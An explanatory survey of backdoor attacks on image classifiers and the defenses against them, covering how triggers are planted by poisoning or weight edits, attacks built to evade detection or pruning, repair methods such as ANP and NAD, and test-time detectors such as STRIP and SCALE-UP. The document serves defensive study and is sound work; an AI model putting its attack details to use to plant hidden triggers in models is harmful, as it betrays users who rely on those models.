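# Defending a backdoored model at test time or with very little clean data, including repair by Shapley estimation

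## What a backdoor is and how a defense is scored

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker puts into a machine learning model, either by tampering with its training or by editing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) afterwards. The model works normally on ordinary inputs. When an input carries the trigger, a particular pattern or change, the model outputs the target label, which is the answer the attacker chose. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

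Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished network and adapt it, which gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for US traffic signs that misclassified about 90% of stop signs as speed limits when a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, was at the bottom of the sign. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labeled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A buyer who tests the model on held-out images won't notice the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

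By the time anyone suspects a backdoor, the original training data may be unavailable and retraining may be too expensive. The defender then has only the model, the inputs it receives, and perhaps a few trusted examples.

### How the backdoor gets in

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and ships. Suppose an attacker picks 500 of these images, or 1%, pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The victim then trains a network on the altered dataset with the usual code and architecture.

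Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. A dog image with the square is now labeled "airplane", while similar images without it are labeled "dog", and only the square accounts for the difference. The network can fit both labels by detecting the square and letting it override everything else. Guan, Liang and He ran the BadNets attack at this 1% rate in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*. Their network classified 91.23% of clean test images correctly and gave the target label to 90.22% of the triggered ones. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports 93.65% clean accuracy for the same architecture trained on untouched data. The backdoor lowered accuracy by about two points, which few users would notice.

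Networks can learn triggers very quickly. In an experiment in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021), a network gave the target label to about 95% of triggered images after a single pass through the training data, when its accuracy on the training set was still below 30%. The learned response can also be concentrated in particular neurons. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. These neurons still responded after the researchers retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, and accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish images but 61.6% on triggered ones. Pruning defenses, which remove selected neurons, rely on this concentration.

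Altering the training data is only one way to plant a backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can design the trigger and the weights together. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also describe attacks that edit the weights of a finished model or flip single bits in the memory of the machine running it. Screening the training data does not protect against weight edits or bit flips, because neither changes that data.

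### Why one score is not enough

Two numbers describe a backdoored model, before and after a defense:

- **Clean accuracy (ACC)** is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. A defender wants it high.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. A defender wants it low.

The triggered images should come from classes other than the target. If the target class is "airplane" and the model labels an airplane with a white square "airplane", that isn't evidence that the backdoor worked, because the label is also correct.

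For example, a test set might contain 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class, with "airplane" as the target class. The triggered set is the 900 images from the other classes with the square pasted on. Four invented models might score as follows.

| Model | Clean images correct, of 1,000 | ACC | Triggered images called "airplane", of 900 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defense | 910 | 91% | 810 | 90% |
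| Ruined: answers "cat" to everything | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| Repair that missed most of the backdoor | 920 | 92% | 594 | 66% |
| Successful repair | 890 | 89% | 18 | 2% |

In the table, the ruined model has the best ASR and the failed repair has the best ACC. Published results include milder versions of both. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Guan and colleagues, Fine-Pruning, an early defense that removes neurons that activate little on clean images, left an average ACC of 92.51% and an average ASR of 66.09%. On another architecture, VGG19, a defense that changes the training procedure, DBD, reduced the average ASR to 8.49%, but its average ACC was 56.71%, compared with 89.88% for the undefended models. To limit such damage, experimenters often decide in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for example, stops pruning once clean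 accuracy has dropped by more than 5%.

The same paper also computes ASR on a clean model, using the same triggered images. This baseline is useful because a model with no backdoor still misclassifies some birds as airplanes, with or without a white square, so the lowest ASR a defense can realistically reach is somewhat above zero.

A low ASR also doesn't show whether the model now labels triggered images correctly. If a defense changes the label of every triggered dog from "airplane" to "frog", the attack fails but the label is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true label. *BDFirewall* (2025) calls the same idea poisoned sample accuracy. ASR and robust accuracy sum to at most 100%, since no image can receive both the target label and a different true label. The remainder is the share of triggered images assigned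 to some third class. In BackdoorBench, this share grew with the number of classes in the dataset and was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and largest on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

Some papers fold ACC and ASR into one number, the defense effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in ACC) + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. For the invented models above, the successful repair scores 0.93, the repair that missed most of the backdoor 0.62 and the ruined model 0.545. A middling DER can describe a model whose backdoor still works or one that is too inaccurate to use, and the reader needs the separate ASR and accuracy scores to tell which. Those scores are also averages, so they can hide damage to individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that cut ASR to 0.05% and slightly raised overall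 accuracy, while accuracy on the worst-hit class fell by at least 24 points.

### Seven attacks that recur in the experiments

BadNets, which uses a pasted patch as its trigger, is the oldest of the seven attacks and the easiest to picture. The other six are mostly designed to make the trigger harder to see or reconstruct.

*Blended* lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as the overlay. Each pixel becomes αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the original pixel, k the overlay's pixel and α the strength of the overlay. Against a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned ones were enough for an ASR above 80%. The attacker can keep α small in the training set, where someone might inspect the images, and raise it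 when using the backdoor.

*SIG* adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added the stripes only to images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. The attacker must alter more images this way, because the network can classify them by their content and so learns to rely less on the stripes.

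In *LF* (low frequency), Zeng and colleagues use a smooth pattern across the whole image as the trigger. It leaves none of the sharp, high-frequency traces that they found in most earlier triggers. A simple detector caught 98.5% of those earlier triggers on average.

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) trigger the backdoor by warping the image slightly, without adding anything to it. They move the pixels along one fixed field of small displacements. They also train the network to answer correctly under other, random warps, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. People who tried to sort clean images from triggered ones misjudged 28% of the WaNet set and under 8% of the set for each of four older attacks.

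*Input-Aware*, which some papers shorten to IAB, gives every image its own trigger, generated by a second network trained together with the classifier. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) reports an ASR of 99.32% on CIFAR-10 when each image carried its own trigger. When images carried triggers made for other images, the classifier still gave the right label 88.16% of the time.

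*SSBA* (sample-specific backdoor attack) also varies the trigger, but its attacker only has to alter training data. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) use a network that hides a short text string in each picture as faint noise. The same string produces different noise in each picture.

| Attack | Trigger | Area | Fixed or per input | Labels of poisoned images | What the attacker controls |
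|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | pasted patch | local | fixed | changed | data |
| Blended | faint overlay | whole image | fixed | changed | data |
| SIG | sinusoidal stripes | whole image | fixed | correct | data |
| LF | smooth pattern | whole image | fixed | changed | data |
| WaNet | slight warp | whole image | fixed | changed | training |
| Input-Aware | generated pattern | local | per input | changed | training |
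| SSBA | hidden string as noise | whole image | per input | changed | data |

Sources disagree about how to classify WaNet. BackdoorBench lists it as sample-specific, presumably because the warp changes different pixels in different pictures. But the warp itself is constant, so a defender who recovered it could apply it to any image.

A defender can hope to cover up or cut out a trigger confined to one area, such as a patch, but not a warp, which has no single location. Whether the trigger is fixed affects more defenses. For instance, trigger inversion searches for one small change that sends every input to the same label, and against Input-Aware there may be no such change. Li and colleagues argue that the main defenses of their time, including pruning, all depended on a trigger shared across inputs.

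A trigger that changes with each input defeats some ways of searching for it, but does not by itself make the backdoor hard to remove. Guan and colleagues tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance, on CIFAR-10. It cut ASR to 4.09% for Input-Aware and 2.19% for SSBA, which both use per-input triggers, but left it at 37.01% for Blended, whose trigger never changes. A defender with only the finished model has no labels to inspect, so the labels matter most to someone who can see the training set, where a dog marked "airplane" stands out.

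### Two meanings of "poisoning rate"

Papers use "poisoning rate" for two largely unrelated quantities. The training poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered, which in the example above is 500 of 50,000 images, or 1%. The triggered share of traffic is the share of inputs to the running model that carry a trigger. Guan and colleagues use "poisoning rate" for both. They train most of their CIFAR-10 models on sets with 1% of the images altered, and their defense then works from a batch of 100 incoming images, ten of which (10%) carry the trigger.

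The attacker sets the share of altered training data once, before or during training, but can change the share of live inputs that contain the trigger at any time. A model trained on 1% altered data might receive triggers in half of its inputs on one day and in none for the following year. The share of triggered inputs determines how much evidence is available to a defense that learns from live inputs.

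The training poisoning rate affects whether the backdoor works. At 1% of CIFAR-10, WaNet failed to implant a working backdoor, as did LF and SSBA on VGG19, so Guan and colleagues raised the rate to 10% in those cases. But a higher rate can also make the backdoor easier to remove. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models (trained them a little further on clean images), the remaining ASR first rose with the training poisoning rate and then fell sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more.

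The percentage reported for SIG can also be misread, because Barni and colleagues count it within the target class. With ten classes of equal size, altering 20% of one class alters 2% of the whole training set.

### When a defender can act

Before training, a defender can screen the data for suspicious examples, and during training, change the procedure so that the network does not learn the trigger. After training, the defender can inspect the model or repair its weights, and while the model is running, flag triggered inputs or correct its answers to them. These options require different data, and someone who receives a finished model from a stranger can use only the ones that apply after training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defense papers. Nearly 60% propose defenses that act after training and 33% propose defenses that act during it, though most were tested only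 against older attacks that change labels. Repairing a model and guarding it in use can overlap, as in the method of Guan and colleagues, which repairs the weights using inputs that arrive after deployment.

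## Choosing a defense by the data and access available

A defender's options depend mostly on how much trustworthy data they have and on whether they can change the model or only send it inputs. Methods may not be interchangeable even though papers often test them on the same dataset and attacks, because one may start from 5,000 verified images and another from ten. The table sorts the main options by what the defender has.

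| What the defender has | Defenses that fit | What they deliver | What the defender must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training and the whole training set, possibly poisoned | Decoupled training (DBD) | A new model | That the attacker changed only the data |
| A full clean training set | Retraining from scratch | A new model | That every example is clean |
| A few percent of clean data, and the weights | Fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), attention distillation (NAD), Neural Cleanse | A repaired model | That the examples are clean and resemble the training data |
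| One clean image per class, and the weights | Shapley pruning | A repaired model | The same, and that trigger inversion finds a usable stand-in for the trigger |
| No clean data, but the weights and live inputs | Repair from live inputs; Shapley pruning on images reconstructed from the model | A repaired model | For live inputs, that some of them carry the trigger |
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Detectors that compare answers to altered copies of an input; input purification | A rejected input or a corrected answer | That alterations affect triggered and clean inputs differently |

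Most repairs of a finished model belong in the third row. They need clean data equal to about 5 to 10% of the training set, which is 2,500 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. DBD needs the full training set, but none of its images have to be verified as clean.

### When the defender controls training

A defender with a clean copy of the full training set can discard the suspect model and train a new one from random weights. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studies a user who sent a training set to a cloud provider and received a network with a backdoor. This user could retrain, but training AlexNet, an early image classifier, from scratch could take more than six days, while the paper's fine-tuning runs on it finished within an hour.

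A small clean set is not enough to train an accurate replacement for a backdoored model. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained a small network from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10. It classified 61.21% of test images correctly, compared with 85.65% for a backdoored network of the same design trained on all the data. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a new model that learns from a backdoored model's outputs can acquire the backdoor even when the training data is clean.

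DBD suits someone who has the whole training set but cannot tell which images an attacker changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, noticed that ordinary training pulls triggered images together into a cluster of their own inside the network. When they trained without labels, each triggered image stayed near others of its true class. Their defense has three stages:

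1. Remove every label and train the body of the network by self-supervised learning, so that two randomly altered copies of one picture produce similar internal features. No label connects the trigger to the target class at this stage, and the random alterations damage the trigger.
2. Freeze the body and train only the final layers, this time with the labels. A triggered dog now lies among the other dogs, so the label "airplane" fits it badly and its loss (the measure of error in training) stays high. Keep the half of the training set with the lowest loss.
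3. Remove the labels from the other half and fine-tune the whole network on both halves with semi-supervised learning, which can use unlabeled images.

The method needs a lot of data because it trains a network from scratch and then discards half the labels. It tolerates poisoned data because the first stage ignores labels and the second discards most of the suspicious ones. When Huang and colleagues replaced the self-supervised stage with ordinary training, the ASR for BadNets was 100%. With a self-supervised body but no third stage, it was about 5%, and clean accuracy was 82%. The full procedure gave an ASR of 0.96% and an accuracy of 92.41%, about 2.5 points below that of a model trained without a defense.

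Guan and colleagues got worse results when they ran DBD on CIFAR-10 with a lower training poisoning rate and a similar network. They measured an average accuracy of 75.93% and an average ASR of 15.49%. On Tiny ImageNet the average ASR was 99.18%, so the defense gave almost no protection. Neither paper explains the difference, so anyone who uses DBD has reason to measure the new model's accuracy before relying on it.

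### Repairs that use a few percent of clean data

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean images. Liu and colleagues explain that this often fails because some neurons respond only to the trigger. These neurons output zero on clean images, so fine-tuning leaves their weights unchanged. In a network that recognizes spoken digits, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate only from 77% to 43.5%.

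Fine-pruning removes those neurons first. The defender runs clean images through the network, averages the output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and prunes from the lowest average upward until accuracy on the clean images falls by a set amount. The first neurons pruned usually respond to nothing, and the next respond only to the trigger. In three test networks, the ASR dropped sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The defender has no trigger to test with and can't measure this drop, so clean accuracy determines when to stop. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. On the spoken digits, pruning and fine-tuning together left an ASR of 2%.

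Fine-tuning also helps against an attacker who expects pruning. Such an attacker can remove the network's idle neurons, train the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then put the idle ones back as decoys. Liu and colleagues built this attack for a face recognition network, and pruning alone removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Because the backdoor shares its neurons with ordinary recognition, fine-tuning on clean images changes their weights, and fine-pruning cut the ASR to zero.

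ANP finds suspicious neurons by disturbing them. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ. Every δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε, and the method searches for the values that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, most of these errors go to the target label, even though no image contains a trigger, because the disturbance activates neurons that clean images leave dormant. ANP then assigns each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and chooses the masks that minimize

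α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss on the clean images, and the maximum is over the allowed values of δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second penalizes neurons that make it fragile. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4 and α to 0.2, and pruned every neuron whose final mask value was below 0.2. This removed 233 of 4,810 neurons against the Blended attack.

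ANP can work with less data because it fits 4,810 masks instead of retraining the network's 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, it brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks. Guan and colleagues gave it 5% of Tiny ImageNet and still measured an average ASR of 46.11%. Clean images per class is a better measure of a data budget than a share of the dataset. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so 5% is 25 images per class, while 1% of CIFAR-10 is 50. This difference may not fully explain the higher ASR, since the attacks and training poisoning rates also differed.

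NAD uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on the clean images and calls it the teacher. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images with an extra loss that pulls its attention maps toward the teacher's. An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. For each position, Li and colleagues square the activations of all the layer's channels and add them up. The student minimizes

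classification loss + β · Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

where A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps for one layer, and the sum runs over several layers. Since a map combines all channels, the student's backdoor neurons can receive a correction even when clean images do not activate them, which is what plain fine-tuning lacks. With 5% of the clean data, NAD reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while fine-tuning left 37.36%. The clean images have to serve twice, first to make a teacher with a weaker backdoor and then to train the student.

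*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, runs trigger inversion once for each class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target label. The defender then adds the recovered change to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model until it ignores the change. The search needs enough images to find a change that works on images in general, and the fine-tuning needs more. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, put the requirement at 10% of the training data. More data does not help against every kind of trigger, though. When Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with 5% of the clean data, the ASR fell to 2.33% for the BadNets patch but stayed at 98.52% for the WaNet warp.

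A later method in this group, reconstructive neuron pruning, also uses a small clean set. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first train the model to make more errors on the clean images, then train it to recover on the same images, and prune the neurons this process exposes.

### What happens when clean data runs short

Wu and Wang repeated their experiments with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images, so their results are the most direct evidence among these papers of how having little clean data affects repair. The table gives the ASR remaining after each repair, averaged over five runs. Before repair, the ASR was at or very close to 100%.

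| Attack | Repair | 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Fine-tuning | 0.86% | 47.17% | 100.00% |
| Blended | Fine-pruning | 0.38% | 65.39% | 99.95% |
| Blended | ANP | 2.13% | 0.46% | 5.70% |
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | 2.60% | 11.70% | 82.58% |
| BadNets | Fine-pruning | 1.83% | 5.34% | 30.71% |
| BadNets | ANP | 3.34% | 0.45% | 0.45% |

With 5,000 images, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and ANP all work, and there is little reason to prefer one. With 50, fine-tuning and fine-pruning do nothing against Blended, while ANP still works but lowers clean accuracy by several points. Small differences between the results deserve little weight. ANP's result for BadNets, including the standard deviation, is identical at 500 and 50 images, which may be a copying error, and the 5.70% for Blended has a standard deviation of 8.87 points.

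Fine-tuning fails because of overfitting. A trained network already classifies nearly all of a small set correctly, so there is little error to correct and the weights barely change. Wu and Wang suspect this is why fine-tuning with 500 images preserved more of both the clean accuracy and the backdoor than fine-tuning with 5,000. A higher learning rate forces larger changes, but the network then overfits to the few images it sees. In one such run with 50 images, against a version of Input-Aware with several target labels, clean accuracy fell from 94.10% to 60.45%.

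Another problem with fine-pruning is that it ranks neurons by their average activation. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an average over 50 images is about ten times noisier than one over 5,000. Fifty CIFAR-10 images include about five ships, so a neuron that responds to a feature found on one ship in ten may not be activated by any of them, and will then look as dormant as a backdoor neuron. Guan and colleagues also say that activation rankings are inaccurate to begin with and get worse with few samples. It is also harder to decide when to stop pruning. With 50 images for checking accuracy, each one changes the result by two percentage points, so the defender can hardly tell a harmless loss from a serious one.

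NAD also weakens as data shrinks. Li and colleagues found that the average ASR after NAD was close to zero with 20% of the clean data, 7.22% with 5% and 35.93% with 1%. Fine-pruning gained almost nothing from the extra images in the same experiments. Li and colleagues think the last layer of their narrow network had so few neurons that ordinary and backdoor functions were mixed in them. If so, ranking the neurons more precisely would not have helped.

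How much data a repair needs also depends on the attack. In Wu and Wang's tests, fine-pruning with 50 images cut the ASR for SIG, the striped trigger, to 0.13%. A defender doesn't know which attack they face, so it is sensible to plan for Blended.

### Assumptions behind the results

All the repairs in the previous two sections assume that the defender's data really is clean. Guan and colleagues warn that a very small share of triggered images in a fine-tuning set can preserve the backdoor. This rules out some convenient sources, such as a sample from whoever supplied the model, or recent inputs that a detector has passed as safe. The labels also need to be correct, because a repair that minimizes error on wrong labels will teach the model those errors.

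The experiments also take their clean data from the same dataset as the training data, so the two match. Wu and Wang trained on 90% of CIFAR-10 and took their clean images from the remaining 10%, while Huang and colleagues took theirs from the training set itself. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic for models that thousands of people download from public repositories, and consider it more reasonable to assume access to new data of the same kind. Such data can also be hard to get. If the defender's photographs come from a different camera or cover only some of the classes, neurons that the missing images would have activated can appear inactive, and a pruning method may remove them.

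Repair from live inputs needs no clean data, but it does need triggered inputs to learn from. It can't start until the attacker does, and by then the model has already given wrong answers to some triggered inputs. If triggered inputs are rare, the defender can collect traffic until enough of them have arrived. This worked when Guan and colleagues tested it with 1% triggered traffic, though less well than with their usual 10%.

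Every method that keeps the old model, except those in the last row of the first table, assumes that the defender can edit its weights. Someone who pays for answers from an online service can't do this, and Abad and colleagues point out that someone who fine-tunes a closed model through such a service can't either. Having the weights isn't always enough. ANP disturbs the parameters of batch normalization, a rescaling step between layers, so Guan and colleagues could not run it on their VGG19 models, which lack that step.

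Some reported results also assume that the defender can tune a method's settings against the attack. Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, and Huang and colleagues reported NAD's best result from a search over settings. A real defender can't tune this way, because measuring ASR requires triggered images. Settings can matter a great deal. When Wu and Wang searched for ANP's disturbances in ten steps instead of one, the ASR for Blended rose from 0.46% to 31.34%. They suggest tuning against a known attack and reusing those settings, which worked when they tuned on BadNets and then repaired Blended. For NAD, Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, which doesn't require the trigger.

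Finally, the model may have no backdoor. Repairing it as a precaution then lowers its accuracy with no benefit, and most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss this case.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide whether the model is replaceable. With the full training set and enough computing power, train a new one from random weights, in the ordinary way if the data is trustworthy and with DBD if it isn't. Compare its clean accuracy with the old model's.
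2. If the old model has to stay, find out whether its weights can be changed. If not, the remaining options are to reject suspicious inputs or purify them. These defenses add work to every input and leave the backdoor in place.
3. Count the clean examples per class, and check who collected and labeled them. Set some aside for measuring accuracy, and don't use those in the repair.
4. Match the repair to the count. With several hundred examples per class, try NAD and ANP and compare the results. With a few dozen, prefer ANP. With one per class, use Shapley pruning. With none, use the version of Shapley pruning that reconstructs images from the model, or collect live inputs if there are signs of an attack.
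5. Plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and tune the repair on that copy, where ASR is measurable. Then apply the same settings to the real model.
6. Keep screening inputs after the repair, at least until tests give some reason to trust it.

Suppose a hospital downloads a classifier that sorts skin photographs into ten classes. The developer trained it on 50,000 images and won't share them. The hospital has 600 photographs that its own doctors took and labeled, 60 per class, and it can edit the weights. Retraining from scratch on 600 images would give a poor model. Fine-tuning alone would be risky, because with this much data it left almost half of the images with the Blended attack's trigger classified as the target class. The hospital could run ANP on 500 photographs and keep 100 to check accuracy, although 100 images would reveal only a large loss. If its cameras differ from the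 developer's, it should check accuracy for each class. Until the hospital has tested the repair, a doctor should review any photograph that a detector flags.

An online marketplace might have 20,000 pictures that its staff have checked, but send sellers' pictures to an outside moderation service that returns only a label. It has more than enough data for any of the repairs, but can't apply them without the model's weights. It can use the checked pictures to set a detector's threshold, by measuring how often the detector flags a clean picture, and send flagged uploads to staff. It could also replace the service with its own classifier, trained on the 20,000 pictures. It should train that classifier on the labels its staff assigned, since the service's labels come from the model it suspects.

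## Flagging triggered inputs as they arrive

A detector scores each incoming input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The defender can then reject flagged inputs or have a person review them.

The main detectors rely on the same difference between triggered and ordinary inputs. A network recognizes an ordinary cat by many features, such as its ears, fur and outline, but a single feature, the trigger, decides the label of a triggered image. A triggered prediction therefore often survives a disturbance to the image or the network that would change an ordinary one. It can also change suddenly if the disturbance destroys the trigger.

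Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, but another common measure, F1, does. It combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger) with recall (the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags):

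F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Disturbing the input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with other pictures. One of their examples is a handwritten 8. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network gave the blends quite different labels. When the 8 carried a trigger, the network labeled every blend 7, the target label. STRIP works as follows:

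1. Blend the input with N clean images, usually 100.
2. Run the blends through the network and record the probability yᵢ that it gives each class i.
3. Compute the entropy of each blend's probabilities, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ. It is zero when the network is certain and highest when every class is equally likely.
4. Average the entropies, and flag the input if the average is below the threshold.

The formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether the blends agree, so a network that confidently gave every blend a different label would also score zero. In practice, the score separated images with simple triggers from clean images well. On CIFAR-10, with a small network, a threshold set to flag 1% of clean images caught all 2,000 triggered images for each of two visible triggers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same setting missed 1.85% of images with a square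 trigger, although the paper's text gives a miss rate below 1%.

STRIP depends on a trigger that works on almost any image and survives blending. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender has triggered examples to study. STRIP can also miss triggers made for one image or spread thinly over it, because blending can stop them from working. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.475 for WaNet and 0.498 for SSBA, no better than guessing. A trigger's size alone is less of a problem. STRIP separated images with a faint Hello Kitty overlay from clean ones without error, but the margin was narrow, with a highest triggered entropy of 0.0024 and a lowest clean entropy of 0.0035.

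SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, while STRIP needs class probabilities. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and cuts off anything above the maximum brightness. Its score is the share of these copies that keep the label of the original:

SPC(x) = (number of n in {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / 5

Here C(x) is the label the network gives to image x. An input that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8, and a high score is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet and no clean data, the AUROC ranged from 0.816 to 0.971 across six attacks.

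Images from some classes keep their predicted labels under amplification better than images from others. A defender with clean images can correct for this by computing the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score for each class, then subtracting μ/σ for the predicted class from an input's score after bringing the two terms to a similar scale. With 100 clean images per class, this raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, where the correction needs 20,000 clean images in total.

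Guo and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of a network, that amplified triggered images keep the target label when the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks usually poison far less of the training set, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work against them. They also warn that detection may degrade sharply if the network has learned the trigger weakly. Detection held up fairly well when they tested this at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, where the attack success rate was below 70%. The AUROC was above 0.95 for triggered images that received the target label and above 0.8 for all triggered images.

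A more practical weakness is the limited range of pixel values. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that black pixels stay black and white pixels stay white, so some clean images barely change when amplified. A bright trigger can also disappear as the pixels around it turn white. Guo and colleagues themselves found that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They suspect that the networks fit the clean images there so closely that amplification doesn't change those labels either.

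SCALE-UP wrongly flags clean images more often when they belong to the target class. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that it flagged between 54% and 94% of clean target-class images, compared with 19% to 29% of clean images from other classes. If the target label is "airplane", a defender who rejects flagged inputs would reject most clean airplane images.

TeCo also works from labels alone, but looks for uneven responses. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) damaged images with noise, blur, fog, compression and other common corruptions. Most corruptions lowered accuracy on clean images at similar rates. On triggered images, some disabled the trigger quickly and others hardly affected it. For each input, TeCo takes these steps:

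1. Record the network's label for the undamaged image.
2. Apply one corruption at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5. Record the first severity that changes the label, or 6 if none does.
3. Repeat for all 15 corruptions.
4. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the input if it is above the threshold.

Suppose a clean picture changes label at severity 3 under eight corruptions and at severity 2 under the other seven. Its score is 0.50. A triggered picture might keep the target label at every severity under eight corruptions and lose it at severity 1 under the other seven, for a score of 2.49.

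The method can take 75 extra predictions per input. It works better with varied corruptions. Averaged over the experiments, the AUROC was 0.780 with only noise, 0.536 with only digital effects such as compression, and 0.945 with all 15 corruptions. Over five datasets and four networks, Liu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.943 and an average F1 of 0.939. They chose the threshold with the best F1 for each test, which a defender can't do without triggered inputs. The lowest AUROC was 0.682, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT, a small transformer network.

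TeCo does worse when the target label depends on the true one, for example when the trigger shifts every image's predicted label by three classes. Against such attacks on GTSRB, its average AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.940 for single-target attacks on the same network. The network has to recognize the original object to give the attacker's answer, so corruptions that damage the object probably affect the triggered prediction too.

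### Disturbing the model

IBD-PSC amplifies the network instead of the image, since weights have no maximum value. It changes the batch normalization layers, which rescale a feature a as follows:

b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

In this formula, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are numbers the network learned in training. The defender needs the weights and about 100 clean images:

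1. Multiply γ and β by 1.5 in the last of these layers, then in the last two, and so on, until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Make five altered networks, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. For each input, take the original network's label and average the five altered networks' confidence in it. Flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

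Hou and colleagues argue that triggered images come from every class, so the target class must cover a wider range of features than the others. Amplification pushes features far from their usual values, where the model predicts the class with the widest range. If the target class is "airplane", a clean image of a dog then loses its "dog" label, while a triggered image of a dog keeps its "airplane" label.

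By the same argument, a clean airplane image might keep its label and set off a false alarm. IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images for BadNets, 17% for SSBA, 18% for Blended and 69% for WaNet. Hou and colleagues conclude that the method distinguishes triggered images from clean ones, even those in the target class, but their WaNet result contradicts this.

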